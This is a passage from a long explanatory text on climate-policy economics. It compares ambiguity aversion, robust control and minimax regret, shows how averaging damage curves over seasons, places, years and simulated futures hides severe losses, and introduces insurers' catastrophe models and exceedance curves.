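The early climate applications focused on climate sensitivity. Millner, Dietz and Heal, in *Ambiguity and climate policy*, took 20 published distributions for it, weighted them equally and applied the smooth rule to the results of DICE. They compared unrestricted emissions with two fixed paths, designed to keep carbon dioxide below 560 and 420 parts per million, and did not look for the best policy. They measured the benefit of each path as the percentage change in the constant level of consumption per person that would give the same welfare.

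With the standard DICE damage function, ambiguity aversion made little difference. Raising α from zero to 50 increased the benefit of the 560 path from 0.63% to 0.76% of consumption, and that of the stricter path from 0.09% to 0.25%. An α of 50 is also far above the plausible range, which is roughly 5 to 10 according to the calibration that Millner and colleagues relied on.

They then replaced the damage function with one of Weitzman's, which gives the same loss at 2.5°C of warming but a loss of 25% of output at 5°C, instead of 6.5%. Both sets of runs used the same 20 distributions for climate sensitivity. The benefit of the 560 path was now at least 20% of consumption, and an α of 10 increased it substantially at most levels of risk aversion. The DICE function assumes that high temperatures do limited harm, and a government confident in that assumption will pay little to avoid ambiguity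 about temperature, even if it dislikes ambiguity.

Ambiguity aversion can also reduce abatement. Millner and colleagues proved that its effect depends on whether abatement narrows or widens the gap between the models' predictions of welfare. Abatement usually helps most in the pessimistic models, so it narrows the gap. But if it helped least in those models, an ambiguity-averse government would abate less.

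Berger and colleagues looked for evidence on this point in interviews with 12 climate scientists. Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues had asked them how likely the Atlantic circulation, the system of currents that carries heat northwards, was to collapse at different levels of warming. Of the 11 who answered, eight gave a probability above zero. At 2°C above the temperature in 2000, four of them put it at 5% or more. At 6°C, two put it at 90% and three put it at zero. The scientists disagreed more as warming increased, so cutting emissions would take the world into a range where they agreed more.

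Using these answers and assuming that a collapse would reduce GDP by 20%, Berger and colleagues found that aversion to model uncertainty raised the best level of abatement. The pattern of disagreement among the scientists mattered much more than the planner's attitude to it. This result is reassuring for anyone who finds α hard to interpret, though it rests on 11 people's answers about one kind of catastrophe.

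### Robust control and clean technology

In *Climate Change Uncertainty Spillover in the Macroeconomy*, Barnett, Brock and Hansen (2021) wanted to let a planner take positions between the best guess and the worst case. They combined nine models of how carbon builds up in the air with 16 models of how temperature responds, giving 144 versions of the climate. They also included uncertainty about how steeply damage rises once warming passes about 2°C.

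*Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, an April 2026 draft by Barnett, Brock and colleagues, has a more elaborate design. It again uses 144 climate models with equal baseline weights, and adds 20 equally likely damage curves. At some point between 1.5 and 2.5°C of warming, the planner learns which curve is right. Meanwhile, the planner can pay for research that may one day produce a clean technology and end emissions. The table shows the results at the start of the run for three levels of trust in the baseline. The values of κ aren't comparable with those in the two-policy example because the units differ.

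| | Full trust in the baseline | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social cost of warming, relative to full trust | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Emissions (billion tonnes of carbon) | 9.32 | 9.01 | 8.48 |
| Research spending (share of output) | 0.63% | 1.44% | 3.34% |

A distrustful planner spends far more on research but cuts emissions by only 3% to 9%. Barnett and colleagues also had the planner distrust one part of the model at a time. Distrusting only the climate models left the social cost of warming almost unchanged, and distrusting only the damage curves raised it by 4% to 9%. Distrusting only the odds of a technological breakthrough raised it by 54% when κ was 0.1 and by 144% when κ was 0.05.

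A planner who doubts that research will succeed nevertheless spends more on it. In a simplified version of the model, the median wait for a breakthrough is 33 years under the baseline, while a planner with a κ of 0.05 acts as if it were 66 years. The longer wait makes research less attractive, but a breakthrough would also end the planner's uncertainty about damages, and a planner who dislikes uncertainty values that more. Research spending rises from 0.75% of output under full trust to 2.88% when κ is 0.01, then falls to 1.55% when κ is 0.007, because the planner is by then so pessimistic that research hardly seems worth paying for.

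Barnett and colleagues describe their numbers as illustrations, and their model is too stylised to use for setting a research budget. They also acknowledge that, apart from the averaging over climate models, some of their results are mathematically the same as those for a planner who trusts the baseline completely but has a coefficient of risk aversion of 11 or 21, compared with 2 in Weitzman's examples. A sceptic could therefore say that robust control introduces extreme risk aversion under another name. A defender could reply that distrust can apply to one part of a model and not another, as in the comparison above, while risk aversion normally applies to all of it.

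### Regret across a hundred models

The economist Charles Manski is the main advocate of minimax regret in climate policy. His *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) summarises two studies with Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio. In 2021 they argued that researchers should stop averaging climate models, because the IPCC had found no reliable general method of weighting them, and should instead choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. In 2022 they added disagreement about the discount rate, treating it as a range that covers the rates in the literature. The results supported a rate of 2%. Manski acknowledges that the model was simple and left out uncertainty about damages, the cost of abatement and the path of emissions without new policy.

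Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (July 2026) cover more of these uncertainties in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They built 100 models by combining five scenarios for population, output and emissions, two climate models, two versions of abatement costs and five damage functions. They found the best emissions path for each model, then tested every path in all 100 models. Within each model they averaged over uncertain parameters in the usual way, but they did not assign probabilities to the models themselves.

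The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches zero emissions in 2050. About 80% of the candidate paths get there later, and 30% do so only after 2100. Warming on the chosen path peaks at 2.2°C on average across the 100 worlds, with a range of 1.8 to 2.6°C. Across all combinations of path and world, the average peak is 2.6°C and the range extends to 5°C. Rennels and colleagues also looked for the path with the highest average welfare, weighting the 100 worlds equally, and found that it reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years after the path with the smallest maximum regret.

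The difference comes from an asymmetry like the one in the two-policy example. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon caused four times as much regret on average as emitting too little by the same amount, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as large. Nearly all of the very worst cases used a damage function that Marshall Burke and colleagues published in 2015, in which warming slows economic growth.

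Rennels and colleagues also selected the path with the lowest average regret, to see whether the result depended on worst cases, and emissions again reached zero in 2050. This check is less convincing than it looks. The best attainable welfare in each world does not depend on the path the government picks, so the path with the lowest average regret must also have the highest average welfare. Yet the path they designed to maximise average welfare reaches zero almost thirty years later. The most likely explanation is that they chose the regret-based paths from the 100 candidates but computed the average-welfare path from scratch. If so, some of the gap comes from the list of candidates and not from aversion to regret.

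### When caution favours a gradual path

In the two-policy example, the cautious rules lead to strong abatement because the uncertainty is about damages. They can lead to weak abatement if the uncertainty is about the price of clean energy. Suppose strong abatement costs 2 if clean energy turns out cheap and 8 if it turns out expensive, while weak abatement costs 3 and 4. With a 10% chance that clean energy is expensive, strong abatement costs less on average, at 2.6 against 3.1. But its worst outcome costs twice as much, and its largest regret is 4 against 1, so the cautious rules lead to weak abatement.

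*Robust management of climate risk damages* (Rebonato, Ronzani and Melin, 2023) considers a policymaker who does not know the true parameters of DICE, a climate-economy model, and cannot follow the ideal path for political reasons. The policymaker can choose only a steep cut in emissions, a gradual cut or something close to business as usual. When the uncertainty was about economic growth or the cost of abatement, the gradual cut did best under several rules that use no probabilities, including maximin, and ambiguity aversion did not change this. Even slight uncertainty about the damage function made the steep cut a strong contender, and it did best under some rules.

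The steep path overtakes the gradual one at a damage function exponent very close to the value in DICE. Rebonato and colleagues concluded that research on this exponent would be the most useful for policy. They also found that the gradual path always beat business as usual, even with much stronger growth or much milder damage than DICE assumes. So the rules differ only on how fast to cut emissions.

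This bears on the 2050 result because Rennels and colleagues had five damage functions but two versions of abatement costs, which differ only in when it becomes possible to remove more carbon dioxide from the air than people emit. They note that few usable cost functions exist. If they had tested a wider range of costs, some of the largest regrets might have come from cutting emissions too fast. The planner in Barnett and colleagues' model responds strongly to doubt about technology, but this does not contradict the point, because that planner can pay for research instead of committing to an expensive path.

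### Who draws up the list?

With these rules, a government doesn't have to defend one probability distribution, but someone still has to decide which models to consider. In the two-policy example, removing the severe world from the list reverses the answer under minimax regret. The list of policies can matter too. In the version where strong abatement costs 13 in either world, minimax regret leads to weak abatement. Adding a third policy that costs 17 if damages are mild and 2 if they are severe changes the largest regrets to 11 for strong abatement, 12 for weak abatement and 15 for the third policy. The government would then choose strong abatement because the third policy was added, even though it doesn't choose that policy.

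Manski now shares the worry about the list of models. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) concede that nobody has reason to think any of the six climate models in the 2021 study is correct. They propose giving each possible state of the world a degree of membership between 0 and 1, instead of including or excluding it, and multiplying the regret in that state by its degree of membership. They would also allow a leftover state for everything nobody has thought of, with limits on how good or bad it could be.

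With two policies, each best in one of two worlds, membership works exactly like probability. If the mild world has a membership of 1, weak abatement is the better choice when the severe world has a membership below 1/8. Odds of 1/8 to 1 are the same as a probability of 1/9, the break-even point for expected cost. With more than two worlds, minimax regret and expected cost can lead to different choices, because the first depends on the largest weighted regret and the second on the sum. Dominitz and Manski also stress that memberships don't have to add up to one, so a government can take a newly proposed model seriously without lowering the membership of any other.

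Dominitz and Manski recommend membership weights for minimax regret but not for maximin, because maximin would then depend on a world that cannot happen. If welfare is positive in every world, multiplying it by a membership of zero gives an impossible world the lowest value.

A simpler defence of these rules is that every approach requires a choice of models. An economist who averages the results of several models has to choose both the models and their weights, and one who uses only DICE has still chosen a model. The choice of models is a weakness of these rules, but it gives no reason to prefer an average. Heal and Millner argue that modelling should try to capture the full extent of uncertainty about costs and benefits if it is to keep its scientific credentials, and publishing the list of models at least lets critics see what is missing.

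### One extreme model

Under a worst-case rule such as maxmin, a single outlying estimate can determine the decision. Suppose 99 experts put the chance of severe damages at 5% and one puts it at 30%. The average is 5.25%, and at that probability weak abatement has a lower expected cost than strong abatement, 2.6 against 3.2. Under maxmin only the 30% estimate matters, and strong abatement has the lower expected cost, 3.9 against 5.6. The result would be the same if the other 99 experts all lowered their estimates to 1%.

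The damage function from Burke and colleagues shows how this could happen. If modellers extend it far into the future, the gains to the coldest countries, such as Mongolia and Finland, can reach thousands of times their ordinary GDP. Rennels and colleagues therefore capped each country's gain at 500%. The function fits the historical data Burke and colleagues used, and leaving it out would exclude the possibility that warming slows growth. But a result that depends heavily on one function, with a cap the modellers had to choose, is less robust than one would expect from a list of 100 models.

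The smooth rule offers some protection against unusual models, because a model with little weight has little influence. With equal weight for each of the 100 experts and α at 1, the rule still favors weak abatement. But the government has to supply weights on the models, which is much of what it hoped to avoid. Millner and colleagues say they are somewhat uneasy about this. If a government cannot say how likely each model is to be right, it may need a set of possible weights, then weights on those weights, and so on without end.

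Users of robust control have a different safeguard, which is to work out the probabilities that the imaginary opponent chose and ask whether anyone could believe them. The statistician I. J. Good suggested this check in 1952. In the two-policy example, a κ of 10 raises the chance of severe damages under weak abatement from 10% to 27%, which many people would accept as a cautious figure. A κ of 2 raises it to 98%, which a government might reasonably reject as absurd.

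Barnett and colleagues apply this check to their own model. Warming per trillion tonnes of carbon rises only slightly, from 1.86°C on average to 1.95°C when κ is 0.05. The chance that the breakthrough comes before the news about damages drops from 60% to 22%, so anyone who thinks 22% is too pessimistic should choose a higher κ. The check is a good answer to the charge that worst-case rules are hysterical, but the planner still has to judge roughly whether a probability is reasonable.

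### Plans that do not last

As in Ellsberg's urn example, some of these rules can lead people to reverse their plans when new information arrives. Millner and colleagues explain how this happens with one version of the smooth rule. A government judges all future consumption using its current weights on the models. In twenty years it will have seen more warming and changed those weights, so the rest of the plan may no longer look best. A government that uses ordinary expected utility and updates its beliefs correctly does not have this problem.

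Another version avoids the reversals by working backwards from the last decision and valuing each later stage with the weights the government would hold by then. But the modeller then has to specify how beliefs will change with every possible observation. For 20 distributions of climate sensitivity, Millner and colleagues counted 59 quantities to track, too many for conventional methods. They instead ran two extreme cases, one in which the ambiguity disappears after thirty years and one in which it never does. The two cases gave almost identical results with the standard DICE damages but different results with Weitzman's, so the choice between the two versions matters most when potential damages are largest.

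In their minimax regret analysis, Rennels and colleagues fix each emissions path at the start and run it to 2300, with no chance to change course. Dominitz and Manski note that choosing a complete plan in advance is reasonable when someone has to commit, for example when writing an algorithm that will act on future data. Bayesians reply that a decision maker who is free to wait should consider the data that arrive, not data that might have arrived. No government can bind its successors until 2300, so the Bayesian objection is fair when the 2050 path is treated as a long-term plan. It is weaker against using the path to guide the next few years, provided the government recalculates as it learns.

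Robust control can include that learning from the beginning. In Barnett and colleagues' model, the planner with a κ of 0.05 typically spends 5.9% of output on research just before the truth about damages emerges. Just afterwards, spending ranges from 0.4% at the 10th percentile to 9.5% at the 90th, depending on what the planner learns. This change is consistent with the original plan because the planner expected to adjust.

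## What averaging removes from a damage curve

A simulation could contain 1,000 possible futures, each fifty years long. In each future, output is normal except in one randomly chosen year, when it is 20% below normal. In any given year, about 20 of the 1,000 futures are in their bad year, so the average loss is 2% of 20%, or 0.4% of output. Plotted over time, the average loss is a nearly flat line that varies between roughly 0.2% and 0.6% because there are only 1,000 futures. It never comes near 20%, although every future contains a 20% loss.

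The average is correct, and an insurer covering thousands of unrelated economies like this one could base its premium on it. A single government can't use it in the same way. If it saved 0.4% of output every year, it would take fifty years to save the full 20%. There is an even chance that the bad year would come in the first 25, when its savings would cover at most half of the loss.

Economists can allow for people's dislike of such a gamble by working out the certainty-equivalent loss, which is the steady annual loss that people would find exactly as bad. With relative risk aversion of 2, the value of consuming c is −1/c. If normal consumption is 1, the average of 1/c is

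0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (1/0.8) = 1.005

Steady consumption of 1/1.005, or 0.995, has the same value, so the certainty-equivalent loss is about 0.5% a year. Even with a very high risk aversion of 10, it is only 1.3%. Defenders of average damage curves can fairly say that 0.4% was close.

That defence assumes everyone shares the loss equally. Suppose instead that a quarter of the population loses 80% of its consumption in the bad year and everyone else loses nothing. The national loss is still 20%, but for a person who doesn't know which group they will be in, the certainty-equivalent loss is about 2% a year, nearly five times the average. The calculation also assumes that output returns to normal the following year.

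The gap between 0.4% and 20% is an example of a general rule. The peak of the average is never higher than the average of the peaks:

max over t of E[L_t] ≤ E[max over t of L_t]

L_t is the loss in year t, and E is the average over all futures. In each future, the loss in the worst year is at least as high as the loss in any given year, such as 2060, so the average worst-year loss is at least as high as the average loss in 2060. This holds for every other year too, including the one where the average curve peaks. The two sides are equal only if the same year is the worst, or ties for the worst, in every future.

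A damage curve usually involves averaging over days, places, years and simulated futures. Averaging the weather before calculating the damage can make the average damage wrong, because when the damage function is curved, the damage at the average temperature generally differs from the average of the damages at each temperature (Jensen's inequality). Calculating the losses first and then averaging them gives the right average but hides how widely they vary.

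### Days and seasons

A common way to project damage is to add the projected rise in a region's annual average temperature to each of its daily temperatures, so that January warms as much as July. In a hypothetical region, half the days are winter days at 5°C and half are summer days at 25°C, and each day's damage is the square of the difference between its temperature and 15°C. Average damage before warming is 100. In every row of the table, the annual average rises by 2°C.

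| Warming | Damage on a winter day | Damage on a summer day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C in both seasons | 64 | 144 | 104 |
| 1°C in winter, 3°C in summer | 81 | 169 | 125 |
| 3°C in winter, 1°C in summer | 49 | 121 | 85 |

Spreading the warming evenly across the seasons gives an increase of 4. The true change would be an increase of 25 if summers warm faster than winters, or a fall of 15 if winters warm faster than summers.

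Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner (2026) measured this error in the November version of *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*. They estimated how unexpected weather affects economic growth from data on 1,659 regions within countries, then combined the results with daily climate projections. Using the daily projections instead of an even shift lowered projected annual growth in mid-century by a further 0.052 percentage points, with a range of 0.015 to 0.088. That is about 16% of the damage estimated with the even shift, which is roughly a third of a percentage point of growth a year.

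Adding the same warming to every day of the year understates damage in the northern mid-latitudes, where summers are warming faster than the annual average, and overstates it at high latitudes, where winters are warming faster. Globally, the error disappears if modellers instead add each month's average warming to the days of that month. The missing damage therefore comes from differences in warming between seasons, not between individual days, so modellers can correct for it without simulating individual heat waves.

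The draft from a year earlier, *Climate Shift Uncertainty and Economic Damages* (2025), sets out a version of the method in detail. Fillon and colleagues counted the days each region spent in each 2°C temperature band every year. They estimated how these counts affected the region's economic growth, controlling for rainfall, lasting differences between regions, and good and bad years worldwide. They then built two versions of the 2050 climate. One used the daily temperatures that five climate models project for 2045 to 2055. The other added the average annual warming to every day of the same models' climate without human influence. They applied the estimated growth effects to both versions to find the share of damage missed by assuming that every day warms equally.

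That draft put the missing share at 25%, with results from 4% to 46% depending on the climate model and the emissions scenario. It also found that ignoring the seasons understated damage in every type of climate, including polar climates, whereas the 2026 version finds that it overstates damage at high latitudes. The estimate is still unsettled, given how much it changed in a year, but both versions find that the even shift understates the global total.

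In the 2025 draft, the whole range of temperatures contributed to the missing damage, and extreme days did not account for most of it. But the method was not well suited to finding an effect of extreme days. It limited the influence of the rarest temperatures, because there were too few such days to measure, and it assumed that days beyond the outermost bands do no more harm than days inside them. If a 45°C day is much worse than a 35°C day, this analysis would probably not detect the difference.

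### Places

Averaging over places can cause the same error. If half of a country warms from 10 to 12°C and the other half from 28 to 30°C, its average temperature rises from 19 to 21°C, and a damage function that uses only the national average treats the whole country as mild. The EDHEC Climate Institute found that data from within countries give substantially higher damage estimates than national averages do. Under very high emissions, it projected that the most exposed regions, mostly in the tropics, would lose up to 70% of GDP per person by the end of the century.

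Estrada, Tol and Botzen (2025) combined several of these effects in *Economic consequences of spatial variation and temporal variability of climate change* and found that ignoring differences between places, variability over time and the seasons understates losses by 17% to 45% under high emissions.

A modeller can avoid this bias by calculating the loss in each place before averaging. The global average is then correct, but it can be small even when some countries suffer disastrous losses. A country that produces 0.5% of the world's output could lose a fifth of its GDP and add only 0.1 percentage points to the global loss. Unless other countries send it money, that country bears the whole loss itself.

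Economists can defend a smooth global curve by pointing out that bad years in different regions tend to cancel out. How far they do depends on whether the regions have their bad years together. Suppose there are n regions of equal size, each with the same standard deviation of losses, σ, and every pair has the same correlation, ρ (rho). The variance of the average loss is

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

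The standard deviation is the square root of this variance. The table gives the standard deviation of the average loss as a percentage of the standard deviation of one region's loss.

| Correlation between regions | 10 regions | 100 regions | Unlimited regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 38% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 53% | 46% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 71% | 71% |

If losses are independent, pooling 100 regions cuts the spread to a tenth of a single region's. With a correlation of only 0.2 between regions, the spread falls only to 46%, and adding more regions can't reduce it below about 45%. The 100 regions then smooth losses about as much as five independent ones would.

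Correlation makes an even larger difference to the chance of a very bad year. Suppose each of the 100 regions has a 2% chance of losing 20% of its output in a given year, so the expected global loss is 0.4%. If the regions are independent, ten or more of them will be hit in the same year about once in 29,000 years. Now suppose that disasters happen only in years with a global shock. The chance of a shock in any year is 9.3%, and when one occurs, each region has a 21.6% chance of being hit. Each region's annual risk is still 2%, and the correlation between any two regions is 0.2, but ten or more regions are now hit about once every eleven years. The expected loss is still 0.4%, so the damage curve is the same in both cases.

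Real hazards differ in how strongly they are correlated. *Climate damage projections beyond annual temperature* (Waidelich, Batibeniz and colleagues, 2024) points out that extreme weather is less correlated across places and over time than annual temperature is. A cloudburst may flood one valley and miss the next, while a hot year often affects a whole continent. Pooling therefore justifies a smooth global curve better for flood losses than for heat losses. The justification is weakest for indirect effects that reach many countries at once, such as a jump in world food prices.

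### Years

The most obvious thing missing from a damage curve is the difference between one year and the next. For global temperature and a formula like the one in DICE, where the loss is proportional to T², leaving it out has almost no effect on the average. Write the temperature in a given year as μ + e, where μ is the underlying warming and e is a random departure that averages zero. Squaring this gives μ² + 2μe + e². Over many years the middle term averages zero, because warm and cool departures cancel, which leaves

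E[T²] = μ² + σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the yearly departures. Suppose the underlying warming is 3°C and σ is 0.15°C. The average of T² is then 9.0225 instead of 9, and the average loss rises from 3.120% to 3.128% of output. But a year 0.3°C warmer than the underlying trend has a loss of 3.8%, and one 0.3°C cooler has a loss of 2.5%.

Year-to-year variation can matter more than this calculation suggests. In *Temperature variability implies greater economic damages from climate change*, Calel, Chapman, Stainforth and Watkins (2020) added random noise, matched to past variability, to a simple physical model of global temperature. They ran 10,000 temperature paths, some of which stayed above or below the underlying trend for decades. With the highest emissions, the present value of total damage was $486 trillion without noise, and with noise it had a 5% chance of exceeding $563 trillion.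 With the lowest emissions, it was $30 trillion without noise, and with noise the middle 90% of outcomes ranged from 30% below that to 52% above it.

Calel and colleagues then asked how much a risk-averse planner would pay today to remove the swings and keep the underlying trend. The amount ranged from $3 trillion with the lowest emissions to $32 trillion with the highest, an extra cost equal to 6% to 13% of total damage. When the planner did not know the climate sensitivity either, the amounts rose to $9 trillion and $46 trillion, because a more sensitive climate in their model is both hotter on average and more variable. These sums are much larger than the T² calculation would suggest, partly because they include the planner's dislike of risk and partly because the study used one of Weitzman's damage functions, which is steep at high temperatures.

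The social cost of carbon would hardly change, since the swings would happen with or without one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Calel and colleagues concluded that variability mainly strengthens the case for adaptation, which means preparing for damage that cutting emissions can't prevent. Ignoring the swings could therefore do much more harm when governments use damage models to plan flood defences or reserves than when they use them only to value emissions.

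Global temperature is also a poor measure of the weather that does the damage. Waidelich and colleagues combined projections of local weather from 33 climate models with statistical estimates of how six features of the weather affect regional output. They compared each year in a world 3°C warmer with a world that had stopped warming at recent levels. The table shows the average effect of each feature on global GDP.

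| Feature of the weather | Average effect at 3°C |
|---|---|
| Annual average temperature | −10.0% |
| Annual rainfall | +0.2% |
| Rain on extremely wet days | −0.2% |
| Unusually wet or dry months | −0.2% |
| Day-to-day variation in temperature | +0.1% |
| Number of wet days | +0.2% |

Together, the four measures of variability and extremes have an average effect close to zero. This counts against the view that extreme weather raises average damage by a large amount. It also fits how averaging works, since rare, local extremes become small when averaged over a year and the whole world. A global loss of 0.2% from extreme rain can include floods like those in Pakistan in 2022, which cost the country an estimated 2.2% of its GDP.

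Including the extra features did raise the estimate of total damage, but indirectly. With these methods, the estimated global loss at 3°C is 8.2% when the analysis includes only annual temperature and rainfall, and 10.0% when it includes all six features. In colder regions, warming tends to come with smaller day-to-day temperature swings, which are good for growth. An analysis that omits these swings counts this benefit as an effect of warming itself, and so understates the harm from warming.

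The change affects the tail more than the average. Waidelich and colleagues counted the people living in countries with at least a 5% chance of losing 20% of GDP or more. At 3°C of warming, the share of the world's population in such countries rose from 4% with the usual method to 17% with all six features. Most of the increase came from the larger estimated effect of temperature, and little from storms and rain themselves.

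Their finding that extremes add little to the average has limits. In a separate test, extreme heat could account for almost half of the damage they had attributed to annual temperature, so the −10.0% in the table already includes much of the harm from heat waves. They found no significant link between drought and growth, but thought their data might be too coarse to detect one. They also mostly assumed that an economy recovers fully in the year after a shock.

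Calel and colleagues made a similar assumption, because their damage function calculates each year's loss separately and so treats seven droughts in a row the same as seven spread over a century. They suggested that a country might cope with one or two years of drought but collapse in the third. If bad years make later ones worse, this method will understate the average loss as well as hide the spread.

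### Disasters that outrun rebuilding

Rebuilding takes time, even in rich countries. After the storms of 1999, France did not have enough roofers, and repairs took several years. Germany spread about €10 billion of repairs from the 2002 floods over more than three years, although its total annual investment was far larger. Hallegatte and Hourcade (2006), in *Why economic dynamics matter in assessing climate change damages*, built an economic model that includes such delays. In the model, wages and prices adjust slowly, and only a limited share of investment can go to reconstruction in any year.

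In a standard growth model of the kind that underlies DICE, the economy adjusts to shocks at once. In a model with delays, the economy ends up in the same state after a permanent 10% fall in productivity, but it takes a different path. A smooth damage curve describes a gradual fall, which raises unemployment much less than a sudden one in the model with delays. Unemployment rises by about 3 percentage points if the fall comes all at once, by 0.5 points if it is spread over twenty years, and by less than 0.2 points if it is spread over forty.

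The size of a disaster matters too. The table shows the total production an economy loses after a disaster destroys a given amount of capital, with both measured as a percentage of one year's GDP.

| Capital destroyed | No limit on rebuilding | At most 5% of investment for rebuilding | At most 1% of investment for rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.26% |
| 1.25% | 1.04% | 1.26% | 2.18% |
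| 2.5% | 2.08% | 2.98% | 6.64% |
| 5% | 4.27% | 7.86% | 22.06% |

Twenty disasters that each destroy 0.25% of GDP do as much direct damage as one that destroys 5%. If the small disasters are far enough apart for the economy to recover in between, and rebuilding can take up to 5% of investment, together they cost 4.4% of GDP in lost production, while the large one costs 7.9%. If rebuilding can take only up to 1% of investment, the losses rise to 5.2% and 22.1%. A model that uses only the average amount of destruction will calculate the same loss for the twenty small disasters as for the large one.

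Hallegatte and Hourcade then simulated a long series of disasters. At the rate Europe was experiencing at the time, extreme weather destroyed capital worth about 0.05% of GDP a year. Both models gave production losses of about that size, so using the average did not distort the estimate of European losses. They next multiplied both the frequency and the destructiveness of disasters by up to six. In the standard model, which treats disasters as capital wearing out slightly faster, the loss rose steadily to about 2% of GDP. In the model with delays, the loss stayed moderate up to a threshold and then increased sharply.

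Beyond the threshold, the next disaster arrives before the economy has repaired the damage from earlier ones. An economy that can devote 5% of its investment to rebuilding can replace capital worth about 1% of GDP a year. If disasters destroy more than that on average, the backlog of repairs keeps growing. A poorer country with less capacity to rebuild would reach this point much sooner, and Hallegatte and Hourcade suggest that this may help explain why some countries with frequent disasters stay poor. They give the example of Guatemala, which had a hurricane in 1998, three years of drought from 1999 and another hurricane in 2001.

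The mechanism is convincing, but the numbers are much less so. Hallegatte and Hourcade checked the model against only one disaster, the 1999 Marmara earthquake in Turkey, and chose the 5% limit because it matched what happened there. The model also has no government or foreign trade, either of which could speed up rebuilding. The work does establish that the average loss can depend on the timing and size of disasters, so a modeller who replaces disasters with their average cost may get the average loss wrong.

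### Simulated futures

The last average is the one modellers take over thousands of simulated futures. If they calculate the loss in each future first, the mean is correct, given the model and the probabilities they chose, but it may give little information about the outcomes that matter most. For example, *'Climate Value at Risk' of global financial assets* (Dietz, Bowen and colleagues, 2016) estimates the effect of climate change up to 2100 on the present value of all the world's financial assets. It applies value at risk, which banks and insurers use to measure the loss on a portfolio at a given probability over a given period.

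They reasoned that a share or bond is worth the present value of its future payments, that these payments come from company earnings, and that earnings stay a roughly constant share of GDP over long periods. A climate-economy model that projects GDP can therefore give a first estimate of the loss to investors. They used a version of DICE in which warming destroys some capital as well as reducing output, and ran it many times with different values for productivity growth, climate sensitivity, damage at high temperatures and the cost of cutting emissions.

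| Share of asset value lost | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions continue as usual | 1.8% | 4.8% | 16.9% |
| Emissions cut to limit warming to 2°C | 1.2% | 2.9% | 9.2% |

With unrestricted emissions, the mean loss is $2.5 trillion and the 99th percentile is $24.2 trillion. Cutting emissions reduces the mean by only 0.6 percentage points but the 99th percentile by 7.7, so looking only at the means would miss most of the policy's protection.

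The cost of cutting emissions also reduces asset values. After accounting for this cost, Dietz and colleagues found that the policy raised asset values by 0.2% on average, although assets would be worth more without it in roughly 65% of the simulated futures. The policy's benefits in a minority of very bad futures were enough to make the average positive. An investor who knew only the 0.2% figure could not tell whether the policy offered a small but dependable gain or, as here, a probable loss combined with protection against a disaster.

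The 16.9% figure depends heavily on assumptions about damage at high temperatures, for which Dietz and colleagues had no good evidence. They first gave equal probability to every value across the range in the literature. When they concentrated the probability in the middle of that range, the mean fell from 1.8% to 1.5%, while the 99th percentile fell from 16.9% to 9.6%. The mean doesn't show how severe damage in the tail could be, but it is much less sensitive to guesses about the tail, which is a reasonable argument for continuing to report it.

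These figures, like the Congressional Budget Office's percentiles for 2100, do not show how often bad years occur, because they include only the total loss up to 2100 in each simulated future. Dietz and colleagues note that their approach smooths out the short-run effect of extreme weather on the economy.

Drawing percentiles year by year can mislead as well. Only about 2% of the 1,000 futures in the example have a loss in any particular year, so both edges of the usual band from the 5th to the 95th percentile would be at zero, and the average of 0.4% would lie outside the band. The 99th percentile would be a flat line at 20%, which a reader could easily mistake for fifty consecutive years of collapse. A modeller has to count the bad years within each future before averaging anything to find that every future has exactly one.

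## How the chance of a very bad year is calculated

Insurers need to know the chance of a very bad year because a company with only enough money for an average year can fail in a bad one. Their main tool is the catastrophe model, which simulates thousands of possible disasters and the damage each would do to a particular set of properties. It gives the probability of each size of annual loss as well as the average. Economists who want similar probabilities for a whole economy mostly have to estimate them from records of past growth and disasters.

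### Inside a catastrophe model

A catastrophe model starts with an event set, which is a list of simulated storms, floods or earthquakes, each with an annual rate. An event with a rate of 0.001 happens once in a thousand years on average. The list can be far longer than any historical record, so it can include disasters that are physically possible but have not happened.

For each event, the model calculates the hazard, such as the peak wind speed, at every location. It combines the hazard with the exposure, which is the value of the property there, and the vulnerability, which is the fraction of that value a given hazard destroys. If a district has $2 billion of property and a 120 mph wind destroys 5% of its value, the loss there is $100 million. The model adds up the losses in all the districts to get the total loss from the event.

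The climate scientist Kerry Emanuel describes one such calculation in *Physically Based Weather Hazard Modelling* (2023). Emanuel's group used eight global climate models to drive a detailed hurricane model, which produced nearly 100,000 synthetic storms affecting the eastern United States. They estimated the wind damage each storm would do to a large portfolio of insured property in 12,968 zip codes. To keep the calculation manageable, they treated all the property in each zip code as if it were at the zip code's centre.

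To get from single events to yearly losses, modellers often draw the number of events in a year from a Poisson distribution, which assumes that events arrive independently at a steady average rate. The computer picks that many events from the list, adds up their losses and repeats the process for thousands of simulated years. If about 100 of 10,000 simulated years have losses above a certain level, the estimated chance of exceeding that level in any one year is about 1%.

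### The exceedance curve

The result is an exceedance curve:

EP(x) = P(X > x)

The curve shows the chance that the loss in a year, X, is greater than a given amount of money, x. It starts at the chance of any loss and falls as x rises.

*Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), an article published by the Casualty Actuarial Society, gives an example with five possible hurricanes and at most one hurricane a year. The weakest causes a loss of $1 million and has a 4% chance of striking each year. The others cause losses of $3 million (3%), $5 million (1.1%), $8 million (0.6%) and $15 million (0.3%). The chance of losing more than $3 million in a year is therefore 1.1% + 0.6% + 0.3%, or 2%.

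| Amount x | Chance that the year's loss is more than x | Area under this part of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to $1 million | 9.0% | $90,000 |
| $1 million to $3 million | 5.0% | $100,000 |
| $3 million to $5 million | 2.0% | $40,000 |
| $5 million to $8 million | 0.9% | $27,000 |
| $8 million to $15 million | 0.3% | $21,000 |
| **Total** | | **$278,000** |

The article's percentages are slightly lower because its formula allows for several storms in one year. The last column shows the width of each band multiplied by the chance beside it. The total, $278,000, is the expected loss, which insurers call the average annual loss. The expected loss always equals the area under the curve for the year's total loss.

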